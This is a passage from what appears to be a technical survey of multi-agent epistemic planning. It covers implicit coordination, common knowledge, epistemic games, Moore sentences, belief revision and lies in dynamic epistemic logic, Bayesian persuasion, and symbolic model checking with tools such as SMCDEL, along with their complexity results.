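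When several agents act, each must decide based on its own history of actions and observations. A table listing what every agent should do after every possible history is typically huge, as Saffidine, Schwarzentruber and Zanuttini (2018) point out in *Knowledge-Based Policies for Qualitative Decentralized POMDPs*. (A decentralized POMDP is a decision problem in which several agents act under uncertainty and each observes only part of what happens.) Saffidine and colleagues replace the table with one knowledge-based program for each agent. They show that such programs can be exponentially shorter than any plan whose next action can be looked up without reasoning, but again the agents have to reason while they act.

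### When the next step belongs to someone else

A joint program specifies in advance what everyone will do. Often there is no such agreement, and one agent makes a plan that relies on another to continue it. Engesser and colleagues give an example in which Bob wants to borrow his friend Anne's apartment while she is away. Anne is glad to help and puts the key under the doormat. She plans for Bob to arrive, take the key and open the door.

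We can check the middle of this plan with two worlds. In the actual world $w$ the key is under the mat, and in $v$ it isn't. Anne can tell them apart and Bob can't. Bob's action, which we call *try*, is to look under the mat and take the key if he finds it. It has two events:

- $e$, with the precondition that the key is there: Bob now has the key.
- $f$, with the precondition that the key is not there: nothing happens.

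At $w$ only $e$ can happen, and it leads to $(w,e)$, where Bob has the key. So *try* passes the check from outside. It also passes from Anne's point of view, because she knows that $w$ is the actual world. But Bob also considers $v$ possible, and there *try* leads to $(v,f)$, where he has no key. Before he acts, he doesn't know that looking under the mat will get him into the apartment, so Anne can't count on him to do it.

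If Anne first phones Bob and tells him where the key is, the announcement removes $v$. Bob then considers only $w$ possible and knows that *try* will work. Anne doesn't have to tell him to look under the mat, since he can work that out himself.

Engesser and colleagues call this implicit coordination. Suppose agent $a_i$ carries out action $\alpha_i$, and read $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ as "$\alpha$ is applicable, and $\varphi$ is true after it whatever the outcome". The sequence $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ is then an implicitly coordinated plan exactly when

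$$s_0 \models K_{a_1}\langle\alpha_1\rangle\, K_{a_2}\langle\alpha_2\rangle \cdots K_{a_n}\langle\alpha_n\rangle\,\varphi_g.$$

This condition differs from the one for an ordinary plan only in the knowledge operator in front of each step. For Anne and Bob, $K_{\text{Bob}}\langle try\rangle\, h$, where $h$ means that Bob has the key, is false at the start, but $K_{\text{Anne}}\langle tell\rangle K_{\text{Bob}}\langle try\rangle\, h$ is true. The condition is still a formula about knowledge and actions, so the recursive procedure that checks ordinary plans can check it too, with an extra loop over the possible outcomes of each action. The check still needs only polynomial memory.

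Each step has to look right to the agent who takes it when that agent's turn comes, but not to everyone at the start. In another of their examples, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only hand it to agent 2, and neither agent 2 nor agent 3 knows which of them it is for. The plan is for agent 1 to give the letter to agent 2, who passes it on to agent 3. At the start, agent 2 couldn't approve this plan, because the letter might be for agent 2. But the name is on the envelope, so agent 2 will know what to do once the letter arrives. Agent 1 knows this, so the plan is implicitly coordinated for agent 1.

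Other agents may also contribute something that the first agent didn't ask for. In Bolander's version, the present is at the second office, and the father phones a post office employee and says that he wants to have it. An employee who shares this goal can work out that the father needs to know where the present is, and tell him.

The criterion is strict because it assumes that agents act only if success is guaranteed. The real Bob might well look under the mat without a phone call, since he loses nothing by looking. But the criterion also assumes that everyone shares the goal, knows that the others share it, and reasons perfectly about what they know, which makes it lenient in that respect.

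### Able to act, but waiting

Implicit coordination also works with branching plans, which Engesser and colleagues write as policies that assign actions to situations. They prove that at every point an implicitly coordinated policy can reach before the goal, some agent can see that the policy works and has an action to take. But the agents plan separately, and a task may have several good policies.

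Suppose Ann and Ben both want a customer to know about a new address, and either of them could phone. "Ann phones" and "Ben phones" are both implicitly coordinated plans. If Ann settles on "Ben phones" and Ben settles on "Ann phones", each waits for the other and nobody phones. Each plan is sound on its own, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time won't find the problem.

*Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2018) studies this problem. Lazy agents prefer plans in which somebody else makes the next move, so they can end up in a deadlock like Ann and Ben's. Eager agents act whenever they have a plan that begins with an action of their own. They avoid the deadlock, but they may keep acting forever without reaching the goal.

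When several agents can act, a reviewer needs to know how they choose between plans as well as which plans they could find. Suppose a trolley stands in the middle of a corridor with five positions, and the goal is to get it to either end. Ann can only push it left and Ben can only push it right. Ann pushes it one position to the left. Ben plans to push it right three times, so he pushes it back to the middle, and Ann starts again. Here it would help if both preferred the shortest remaining plan. After Ann's first push, she needs only one more, so Ben would leave the trolley alone.

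### Confirmations and common knowledge

When agents must act at the same moment, each needs to know more than what to do when its turn comes. Aucher and Schwarzentruber's Waterloo example is a version of the coordinated attack problem, a standard puzzle in distributed systems. Let $p$ be "Wellington wants to attack at dawn", $W$ be Wellington and $B$ be Blücher. Each message that arrives adds one level of nested knowledge.

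| Messages delivered | Now true | Still false |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from Wellington | $K_B p$ | $K_W K_B p$ |
| 2, from Blücher | $K_W K_B p$ | $K_B K_W K_B p$ |
| 3, from Wellington | $K_B K_W K_B p$ | $K_W K_B K_W K_B p$ |

The first two rows are Aucher and Schwarzentruber's, and the third continues the pattern. (In their model, Wellington's belief in the second row is true only because he no longer considers any world possible. The levels are genuine if each sender knows that the enemy may capture the messenger, as in the version with the two generals.)

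If neither commander would ever attack alone, no fixed number of levels of knowledge is enough. When Wellington attacks, he also attacks in every situation he considers possible, because his decision can depend only on what he has seen. Blücher must attack in all of those situations too, since otherwise Wellington would be alone in some of them. So Wellington knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument, so does Blücher. The argument applies again in every situation that either of them considers possible, and so on without end. Therefore, whenever they attack together, it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

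Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that unreliable messages can't produce this. Their theorem rests on the following assumptions:

- At any time, it is possible that no further message will arrive.
- An agent that receives nothing for some period can't rule out that nobody else has received anything in that period either.
- What an agent knows depends only on its own history: its initial information, the messages it has sent and received, and its clock.

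Under these assumptions, anything that is common knowledge among two or more agents at a given time would also have been common knowledge then if no message had arrived.

For two agents, the proof works backwards from the last message to arrive. Its sender has received nothing since, so the sender considers it possible that the message was lost. Anything that is common knowledge in the actual situation is also common knowledge in every situation the sender considers possible, including the one where this message was lost and one fewer message was delivered. Repeating the argument removes the messages one at a time until none are left.

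Even if every message gets through, the commanders never reach common knowledge of a plan that wasn't common knowledge before, so there isn't even a weak plan for that goal. If the goal requires only a fixed number of levels of knowledge, there is a weak plan, which is to keep sending confirmations and hope that they arrive. There is still no strong plan, because the enemy may catch the first messenger.

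The theorem doesn't apply to a public announcement, because nobody can suspect that somebody else missed it. That assumption is reasonable for people in the same room. A reviewer who models a group e-mail as a public announcement ignores the possibility that recipients suspect others missed it, and may approve a plan that depends on common knowledge the e-mail can't create.

### Opponents who choose their moves

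An opponent may choose when to interfere, rather than doing so by chance. Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2019), in *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, treat planning as a game in which a controller and an environment take turns choosing actions. Both always know the actual state. The goal is about what other agents know, and those agents only watch. The controller needs a strategy, a rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened. The strategy wins if it reaches the goal whatever the environment does.

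A working plan may be useless in such a game. In the running example, telling $a$ privately that the meeting is off and then telling $b$ privately achieves the goal that both know but neither knows that the other does. But if the environment can announce publicly that the meeting is off, the controller loses no matter which agent it tells first. The controller needs more than one move to reach the goal, and the environment can make the announcement after the first. Each agent then knows that the other knows, and this stays true because no action changes any facts.

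Maubert and colleagues also consider teams of agents who act themselves, using only what they know. The table compares how hard it is to decide whether there is a plan, a winning strategy for a controller, or winning strategies for a team. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and it contains PSPACE.

| Available actions | Plan | Controller against environment | Team against opponents |
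|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Public actions that may change facts | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Propositional preconditions and postconditions | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| No restriction | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

In the first row, the game is short because announcements only remove worlds. It is still PSPACE-complete because its two sides alternate like the quantifiers "there is" and "for every". In the third row, the algorithm for the controller has the same time bound as the algorithm for plans, a tower of $k + 1$ exponentials for a goal of modal depth $k$.

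Each team member must satisfy the uniformity condition for branching plans and know which actions are available to it. With public actions, the team's problem is in no harder a complexity class than the controller's, but with propositional actions it is undecidable even for a team of two against one opponent.

The proof uses a game in which the opponent chooses two bits in each round. One team member learns only the first bit and the other only the second, but their moves have to fit together. The problem becomes decidable again if the team has a hierarchy, meaning the members can be ranked so that each knows at least as much as the next, because a better-informed member can then always work out what the less-informed ones will do.

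These results are about finding a strategy. If the reviewer is given one as a finite tree that lists every reply by the opponent, they can check it one path at a time, because each path is a fixed sequence. With public announcements, each path is quick to check, but the tree may be very large. With three possible replies in each of twenty rounds, it has almost 3.5 billion paths.

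## What changes when a plan relies on persuasion or false belief?

In all the plans so far, agents accept any information they receive from an event. Real listeners may doubt the speaker or already be convinced of the opposite. Even a true message that everyone believes can fail to have its intended effect.

### True announcements that become false

Take the initial state $s_0$ again, where the meeting is off and neither agent knows it. Somebody announces to everyone that the meeting is off and $b$ doesn't know it:

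$$p \wedge \neg K_b p$$

The announcement is true at the actual world $w$ but false at $v$, where the meeting is on, so the update removes $v$. Agent $b$ now considers only $w$ possible and therefore knows $p$. This makes the second half of the announcement false, so the whole announcement is now false.

Philosophers call this a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore. Kooi and Ditmarsch (2006), in *The Secret of My Success*, call its announcement an unsuccessful update. They call a formula successful if it always becomes common knowledge when somebody announces it. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) instead requires that a true formula always stay true after its announcement. The two definitions agree for ideal knowledge. The update keeps only the worlds where the formula was true. If the formula always stays true, it holds at every remaining world, and all arrows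 lead to those worlds, so it is common knowledge.

A formula is self-refuting if announcing it always makes it false, and successful if it is always true after being announced. *Bimodal logics with contingency and accident* (2018) proves that Moore sentences, such as "the meeting is off and $b$ doesn't know it", are self-refuting and that their negations are successful. The negation of this example is "if the meeting is off, $b$ knows it". In every world that remains after this announcement, if the meeting is off, $b$ already knew it, and removing the other worlds can't take that knowledge away.

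A reviewer has to evaluate the goal in the state after the update, because telling $b$ that $\varphi$ doesn't guarantee that $b$ will know $\varphi$. Suppose the goal requires that $b$ not know that $a$ knows $p$, and a step of the plan announces "$a$ knows $p$, but $b$ doesn't know that". The second half of the announcement states the goal, but the first half tells $b$ that $a$ knows $p$, so the goal fails. The same announcement, a Moore sentence, works if the goal is only that $b$ know $p$. The recursive procedure gets both cases right because it tests the precondition in the old state and the goal in the new one.

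*To Be Announced* (van Ditmarsch, 2020) treats choosing an announcement as a planning problem. The planner looks for a true announcement after which the goal holds, and the announcement need not be the goal itself.

Repeating a true statement can also make it false. Suppose three children all have dirty faces, each sees only the other two, and it is common knowledge that at least one face is dirty. Their father announces that none of them knows whether their own face is dirty. This rules out exactly one dirty face, since a child with the only dirty face would have seen two clean ones and known. The father's statement is still true, so he repeats it. That rules out exactly two dirty faces, so every child now knows their own face is dirty and the statement is no longer true.

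For a single agent with ideal knowledge, Holliday and Icard proved that the statements that eventually become false when repeated are exactly those the agent can never know. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) connects this result with statements that an agent can't believe. With several agents, one agent can know a statement that becomes false when shared with another. For example, agent $a$ can know that $p$ is true and that $b$ doesn't know it, but telling $b$ this would make it false.

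Saraf and Sourabh (2012), in *Characterizing Successful Formulas*, described the general classification of successful formulas for several agents as a well-known open problem and solved it for a restricted class. A reviewer doesn't need a general classification, because checking a particular announcement in a particular state only requires computing the update.

### When the truth meets a false belief

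Now suppose the meeting is on, so $v$ is the actual world, but $b$ is convinced that it is off. From either world, $b$'s only arrow leads to $w$. Since $b$ is wrong, we write $B_b$ for "$b$ believes" instead of $K_b$, with the same truth condition. Somebody then truthfully announces that the meeting is on. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) gives this example without the meeting.

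| | Worlds | At $v$, $b$ considers possible | $B_b p$ (off) | $B_b \neg p$ (on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $v$, $w$ | $w$ | true | false |
| After | $v$ | nothing | true | true |

The announcement removes $w$, the only world $b$ considered possible. This leaves $b$ with no possible worlds, so $b$ "believes" everything, as Wellington does after Blücher's reply.

If the goal is for $b$ to believe that the meeting is on, the plan passes the check only because $b$ considers no world possible and so trivially believes everything. If the reviewer adds the clause that $b$ must consider some world possible, the plan fails, although an ordinary person would probably say "I thought it was off" and turn up. The model can't give a better answer because it describes what $b$ believes but not what $b$ would believe instead if that belief turned out to be wrong.

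The running example has the same weakness. After $a$ has heard privately that the meeting is off, $b$ wrongly believes that $a$ doesn't know. If somebody then truthfully tells everyone that $a$ knows, this removes both worlds that $b$ considers possible. Private announcements often leave outsiders with false beliefs, so a later step that tells an outsider the truth is worth checking.

*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) counts a plan as valid only if every state along the way satisfies the axioms of the chosen logic. When those axioms require consistent beliefs, this rule excludes plans that leave agent $b$ with no world it considers possible. It also excludes plans to correct a mistaken belief, unless the model has a way to revise beliefs.

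### Ranking the possibilities

A common fix is to let agents consider some worlds more plausible than others. Baltag and Smets developed this approach in *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (2008). Each agent has an equivalence relation, which links the worlds it can't rule out, and a plausibility ordering of those worlds. The agent knows what is true in all of them and believes what is true in the most plausible ones.

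In the example, $b$ now considers both worlds possible but finds $w$, where the meeting is off, more plausible. So $b$ believes, but does not know, that the meeting is off. If $b$ learns from a completely reliable source that the meeting is on, the update removes $w$, leaving only $v$. Then $b$ believes and knows that the meeting is on.

Most sources are less reliable than that. To model them, we rank events as well. A fallible message that the meeting is on has two events:

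- $t$, with precondition $\neg p$: the message is true.
- $l$, with precondition $p$: the message is false.

Agent $b$ can't tell which is happening but finds $t$ more plausible. After the update, one compares the pairs by their events first, and looks at the old worlds only to break ties. In symbols, where $<_b$ means "more plausible for $b$",

$$(x, e) <_b (y, f) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad e <_b f, \text{ or } e =_b f \text{ and } x <_b y.$$

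World $v$ can only combine with $t$, and $w$ only with $l$. Since $t$ is more plausible than $l$, the pair $(v,t)$ becomes more plausible than $(w,l)$, even though $b$ used to find $w$ more plausible than $v$. So $b$ now believes that the meeting is on, but doesn't know it, because $(w,l)$ is still possible.

Under this rule, the newest message always takes precedence. If another fallible message arrives with the news that the meeting is off after all, the ranking reverses again. The order of messages therefore matters, whereas in the running example it made no difference whether $a$ or $b$ heard first.

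A planner can rank the outcomes of its own actions in the same way. In *Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (2015), Andersen, Bolander and Jensen introduced plans that reach the goal if every action has the outcome the planner finds most plausible. This requirement falls between those for weak and strong plans. If Bolander's father thinks the parcel is probably at the first post office, a plan without a branch for the second office meets it. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin point out in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (2024) that this framework is about how plausible the outcomes are, not about false beliefs.

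### Lies and three kinds of hearer

The private announcement $\alpha_1$ can't represent a lie, because its actual event requires $p$ to be true. Van Ditmarsch models what a speaker says by what the speaker believes. Agent $a$ tells $b$ that $p$, and there are three possible events:

- $a$ is truthful, with precondition $B_a p$;
- $a$ is lying, with precondition $B_a \neg p$;
- $a$ is bluffing, with the precondition that $a$ believes neither.

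A truthful statement can be false, since $a$ may be mistaken. Agent $a$ can tell the three events apart, while $b$ thinks $a$ is being truthful. So a successful lie makes $b$ believe that $a$ believes $p$. Whether $b$ then believes $p$ too depends on whether $b$ thinks $a$ could be mistaken. We assume here that $b$ thinks $a$ is well informed.

If $b$ has no opinion on $p$, this works smoothly. If $b$ already believes the opposite, van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of hearer: a credulous hearer accepts the message even if it contradicts their beliefs, a sceptical one ignores it, and a revising one gives up earlier beliefs to accept it. Suppose the meeting is on, and a caller who knows this wants $b$ to believe it is off.

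| $b$'s belief before the call | Credulous | Sceptical | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | believes it is off | believes it is off | believes it is off |
| Believes it is on | "believes" everything | still believes it is on | believes it is off |

The call has one possible outcome in the first row and, depending on the hearer, three in the second. If the goal is "$b$ believes that the meeting is off, and $b$'s beliefs are consistent", the call succeeds only with the revising hearer. Without the consistency clause, it also counts as a success with the credulous hearer. The message and $b$'s initial beliefs don't determine which column applies, so a reviewer has to find out what kind of hearer $b$ is or check all three.

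Sceptical listeners make the description of an action longer. For a public message to one sceptical listener, van Ditmarsch needs three events: the message is believable and true, believable and false, or unbelievable. For two listeners there are seven, because either or both may find it unbelievable. Continuing the pattern gives $2^{k+1} - 1$ events for $k$ listeners, or 2,047 for ten. A listener who rejects the message may still change their beliefs about what the others believe. If $b$ is certain that the meeting is on but thinks that $c$ might have no opinion, then after hearing a message that it is off, $b$ considers it possible that $c$ now believes the message.

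Lies can also become true. In another version of the number puzzle, Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Both know the numbers are consecutive, and there is no upper limit.

1. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number. For her, it could be 1 or 3.
2. Bill lies and says that he knows hers. For him, it could be 2 or 4.
3. Anne believes him. If he had 1, he would know by now that she has 2 and not 0, so she concludes that he has 1. She says that she knows his number, which is an honest mistake.
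4. If Anne had 4, she would have recognised the lie. So Bill concludes that she has 2.

Bill said he knew Anne's number when he did not, and as a result he now knows it. A plan can thus use a false statement to achieve the goal that Bill know the number, while leaving Anne with a false belief. If the goal mentions only Bill, checking whether the plan achieves it won't reveal Anne's false belief.

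In a different conversation, Anne starts by falsely claiming to know Bill's number. Bill has 3, so he knows this can't be true. A sceptical Bill remains unsure whether Anne has 2 or 4. But van Ditmarsch observes that he has a reason to suspect 2. If Anne had 4, she would have known he couldn't believe her, so she would have had little reason to lie. This conclusion doesn't follow in the logic because the logic leaves out the speaker's intentions.

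### How hard is the check when beliefs can be wrong?

Van Ditmarsch models lies to credulous and sceptical hearers as ordinary epistemic actions. The product update handles these actions, so the same recursive procedure can check plans that use them, still with only polynomial memory.

When hearers revise their beliefs, the case for belief needs an extra loop. To test whether $b$ believes $\psi$, the procedure goes through the worlds that $b$ can't rule out. For each, it searches for another that $b$ considers more plausible, and evaluates $\psi$ only if there is none. To compare two worlds, it uses $b$'s ranking of their events at the latest step where $b$ ranks them differently, or of their initial worlds if there is no such step. The extra loop takes time but little memory, so plan verification remains in PSPACE.

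Plan verification is still PSPACE-hard with two agents, and plan existence is still undecidable, because every planning task for agents with ideal knowledge is a special case of this kind of planning. If agents find all worlds and all events equally plausible, belief is the same as knowledge, and the new update is the ordinary one on S5 models.

Checking a plan stays in P when public messages are fallible, because the two events in such a message can't both happen at the same world, so the number of worlds never grows. Finding a plan may be harder. With reliable announcements, every useful step removes a world, which limits the length of a shortest plan and puts the problem in NP. That argument fails for fallible messages, which only reorder the worlds, since a plan might go through many orderings. A search can still decide in polynomial memory whether a plan exists, because there are finitely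 many orderings and each is short enough to write down.

When agents simply accept private messages about facts, a planner only needs to decide how often to use each action, because the order makes no difference. If the agents revise their beliefs instead, the order does matter, so a proof that relies on order being irrelevant doesn't settle whether one can decide if a plan exists.

*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* finds decidable cases by adding an axiom about how the agents' beliefs relate to one another. Its decidability results still hold if the planner repairs states with inconsistent beliefs instead of rejecting the plan.

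Engesser and colleagues store two yes-or-no values for each agent and each fact, instead of using the orderings and the product update. One value records whether the agent's belief about the fact is correct, and the other records whether it is a "mere belief", meaning that the agent has an opinion without observing the fact.

| Correct belief | Mere belief | The agent's situation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | observes the fact, and so knows it |
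| yes | yes | lucky belief |
| no | yes | false belief |
| no | no | no belief |

In the Sally–Ann test, Sally at first sees the marble in the basket. When she leaves, her belief becomes a mere belief, which happens to be correct. When Ann moves the marble, "correct" switches from yes to no, and Sally has a false belief. If she then sees the marble through the window, "correct" becomes yes and "mere" becomes no. Revising her belief takes no other steps and can't make it inconsistent.

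The same two values also describe beliefs about these beliefs, such as Ann's belief about whether Sally's is correct. In the version where Sally peeks and Ann doesn't notice, Ann wrongly believes that Sally is wrong. Beliefs go no deeper than that, so the state stays small, with 13 values for two agents and one fact, and 7,620 for ten agents and twenty facts. Checking a plan therefore takes polynomial time, and Engesser and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning.

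This limits the approach to a narrow range of situations. Actions can only change the facts or make an agent start or stop observing something, so nobody can lie to Sally or talk her out of a belief. Agents also never forget, and they keep believing the last thing they saw. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2024) develops a planning model for environments that change, where an old observation may be out of date.

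Other planners store beliefs as formulas. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) describes one that keeps the old possibilities that fit a new belief or, if none fit, revises each of them so that it does. It reduces revising beliefs about beliefs to revising propositional formulas. This takes a polynomial number of propositional revisions, and the rest of the work takes polynomial time.

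Revision also has to account for what has happened since the agent formed the belief. Suppose Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, and then watches Ann tip the basket into the box. If Sally opens the box and finds it empty, she should give up the belief that the marble is in the box and also conclude that it wasn't in the basket before Ann tipped it. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) therefore uses the history of actions to interpret each new observation. A reviewer who checks only the latest belief against the latest observation would miss the conclusion about the basket.

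Even with a good revision rule, Moore sentences such as "the meeting is off and I don't believe it" need separate treatment. No consistent agent that is aware of its own beliefs can believe such a sentence, so we can't assume that an agent will believe every message it accepts. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern (2018) argue more generally that even principles once called "beyond controversy" become unreasonable when agents have beliefs about their own state of mind.

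### Persuasion without full belief

In the models above, a message either changes somebody's belief or doesn't. van Ditmarsch notes that this leaves out the confidence people gain when several sources independently report the same thing, the difficulty liars have remembering what they told whom, and the effort listeners spend checking claims. A modeler can add "$b$ trusts $a$" as a fact and make it a precondition of believing $a$, but that allows only complete trust or none, so modeling a partly trusted source requires degrees of belief.

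A state contains only facts, the worlds that agents consider possible and perhaps a ranking of those worlds, so it also can't represent emotions or changes in what people want. A caller who frightens $b$ into staying at home, or makes $b$ lose interest in the meeting, may change none of these. The check can't approve or reject such a plan until somebody supplies a rule for how $b$ reacts. Even when $b$ comes to believe that the meeting is off, $b$ might still go.

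Economists deal with two of these gaps, degrees of belief and the step from belief to action, in the theory of Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced it in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially puts the probability that the defendant is guilty at 0.3. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses an investigation in advance and has to report its result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

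If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that always reports "guilty" for guilty defendants, but also does so for innocent ones with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

After a report of "guilty", the probability of guilt is 30 out of 60, or 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows 70% are innocent. Nobody has lied to her, and she has drawn the right conclusion from each report.

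To check such a scheme, one tests whether the recipient does best by following it. Let $\mu(\theta)$ be the initial probability of situation $\theta$, $\pi(s \mid \theta)$ the probability of report $s$ in that situation, and $u$ the recipient's payoff. If report $s$ is supposed to lead to action $x_s$, then for every alternative $y$ we need

$$\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\pi(s \mid \theta)\,u(x_s, \theta) \;\geq\; \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\pi(s \mid \theta)\,u(y, \theta).$$

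Suppose the judge's payoff is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. After "guilty", convicting and acquitting are each worth 0.3, so she has no reason to depart from the scheme. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favour. After "innocent", acquitting is worth 0.4 and convicting is worth 0. With several recipients, one repeats the test for each, assuming the others follow the scheme.

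If the input lists all the probabilities and payoffs, checking takes one sum for each combination of report and action, so it is in P. The growing number of possibilities about who believes what about whom, which makes epistemic plans hard to check, doesn't arise when a single judge hears every report.

But the arithmetic needs numbers that a reviewer may not have. The test assumes that the judge applies probability theory correctly, which people often don't, and that her payoffs are known and stay the same. It also can't measure how persuasive a real speaker is, whether human or AI. The prosecutor's scheme has no margin for error. If it reported "guilty" for 35 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30, even defendants reported guilty would probably be innocent, and the judge would acquit everyone. She would also acquit everyone under the original scheme if she required a 0.51 probability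 of guilt to convict.

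## What can existing software check, and how large a plan?

A program can check a plan when epistemic actions describe every step. A model checker evaluates a formula in a given state, so it can check an existing plan. A planner searches for a plan and tests whether the goal holds in each state it reaches. Its running time includes the whole search, so it is a poor estimate of how long one check takes.

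### Describing worlds instead of listing them

The direct method stores every world separately. SMCDEL, a model checker for dynamic epistemic logic, treats each world as an assignment of true or false to a list of facts. Instead of storing each world, it stores a formula, called the state law, that determines which assignments are worlds.

Take the running example after $\alpha_1$, when $a$ has heard privately that the meeting is off. We add a fact $q$, which means that somebody has told $a$. The whole state then comes down to three formulas:

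- The state law is $q \to p$, because nobody can truthfully tell $a$ that the meeting is off unless it is.
- Agent $a$'s arrows are given by $q \leftrightarrow q'$.
- Agent $b$'s arrows are given by $\neg q'$.

A primed letter stands for the fact's value in the world the agent considers possible. So $a$ always knows whether somebody has told it, and $b$ always thinks that nobody has told $a$. Three of the four assignments to $p$ and $q$ satisfy the state law, and they are the three worlds from the earlier table.

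The second action, $\alpha_2$, adds a fact $r$, meaning that somebody has told $b$. The state law becomes $(q \vee r) \to p$, which five assignments satisfy. The formula for $a$ becomes $(q \leftrightarrow q') \wedge \neg r'$, and the one for $b$ becomes $\neg q' \wedge (r \leftrightarrow r')$. Each private message adds one fact and makes the formulas slightly longer, even if it nearly doubles the number of worlds.

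SMCDEL stores such formulas as binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the facts, always in the same order, in which identical parts appear only once. It can save a great deal of space in the case of the messenger who stops at thirty desks while $b$ watches, where neither discarding nor merging worlds helped. To keep the example simple, suppose that the colleagues also see him going round, but each hears only what he says at their own desk. Let $q_j$ mean that he told colleague $j$ that the meeting is off. The state law is then

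$$(q_1 \vee \dots \vee q_{30}) \to p.$$

Its diagram starts with a test of $p$. If $p$ is true, the assignment is a world, whatever the other values are. If $p$ is false, the diagram tests $q_1$ to $q_{30}$, and the assignment is ruled out if any of them is true. The diagram has 31 tests and describes 1,073,741,825 worlds.

SMCDEL can also evaluate knowledge without visiting the worlds one by one. For agents with ideal knowledge, it translates each formula about knowledge into one about facts:

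$$\|K_i\psi\| = \forall (V \setminus O_i)\,(\theta \to \|\psi\|)$$

Here $V$ is the set of all facts, $O_i$ contains the facts that agent $i$ observes, $\theta$ is the state law, and $\|\psi\|$ is the translation of $\psi$. The quantifier covers all possible values of the facts that $i$ doesn't observe.

Colleague 1 observes only $q_1$. If $q_1$ is true, the state law implies $p$. If $q_1$ is false, all the facts may be false, so the meeting may be on. $K_1 p$ therefore translates to $q_1$, which means colleague 1 knows that the meeting is off if and only if the messenger said so. Agent $b$ observes none of these facts, so $K_b K_1 p$ translates to "$q_1$ is true in every world", which is false.

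*Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) uses the weaker operator $[\alpha]\psi$, under which a plan with an impossible step can pass. Checking a plan in this logic therefore requires writing $\langle\alpha\rangle\psi$ as $\neg[\alpha]\neg\psi$.

### When the description gets large

Behnke and colleagues proved that checking remains hard in the worst case, and that checking simple formulas is in a harder complexity class when the symbolic form is used.

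| What the formula may contain | Worlds listed one by one | Symbolic description |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, but no actions | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Public announcements | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Any epistemic actions | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The first two rows don't mean that the symbolic form is slower, since its input can be exponentially shorter than the list of worlds.

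The hardness proof again uses quantified Boolean formulas, but without any actions. For $\forall p_1 \exists p_2\,(p_1 \leftrightarrow p_2)$, the proof uses two facts, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with no restriction on their values. Agent 1 observes only $p_2$ and agent 2 observes only $p_1$. The formula to check is $K_1 \hat K_2 (p_1 \leftrightarrow p_2)$, in which $K_1$ covers both values of $p_1$ and $\hat K_2$ requires a suitable value of $p_2$ for each. In the earlier reduction, a plan had to create all the truth assignments. Here they are present from the start, because a symbolic description of them takes almost no space.

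In practice, the trouble is that a short formula can have an enormous diagram. Behnke and colleagues use the example

$$(p_1 \wedge p_{n+1}) \vee \dots \vee (p_n \wedge p_{2n}).$$

If the diagram tests the facts in numerical order, it needs at least $2^{n+1}$ nodes, because it must keep every combination of the first $n$ values separate until it tests the remaining facts. For $n = 30$, that is more than two billion nodes, and a single public announcement of this formula is enough to produce them. If the diagram tests $p_1$ and $p_{31}$ first, then $p_2$ and $p_{32}$, and so on, 62 nodes are enough. The largest plan that SMCDEL can check therefore depends less on the number of worlds than on whether somebody has found a good order for the facts.

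Behnke and colleagues also give a procedure that avoids large diagrams. Like the recursive procedure for listed worlds, it generates assignments one at a time and needs only polynomial memory, but it can take exponential time. SMCDEL's method, by contrast, performs well in practice but may need exponential memory.

A third way to represent arrows is a mental program, which is a list of instructions for turning one world into another that the agent considers possible. For an agent who observes every fact except $q$, the program is "make $q$ true or false". The matching formula is longer because it must state that every other fact keeps its value. For an agent who observes only one fact, the formula is short and the program is long. Translating a program into a diagram can make it exponentially larger, and Behnke and colleagues conjecture that translating a diagram into a program can too. They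 recommend writing a task directly in the compact form, because listing all the worlds first uses the memory that the compact form is meant to save.

Their comparison consists of proofs and has no timings. They write that symbolic structures outperform listed worlds in benchmarks of existing implementations, and that they plan to benchmark all the methods against each other. They also leave out states with several designated worlds.

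### Planners that keep the full state

A planner has to store many states at once, so the size of each state matters even more. The most direct approach is still to keep the complete epistemic state, despite its size. *E-PDDL* (2021) names EFP as a planner of this kind, and *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2019) describes the early work on it. The user writes actions in m𝒜\*, a language with English-like syntax, and event models determine what each action does.

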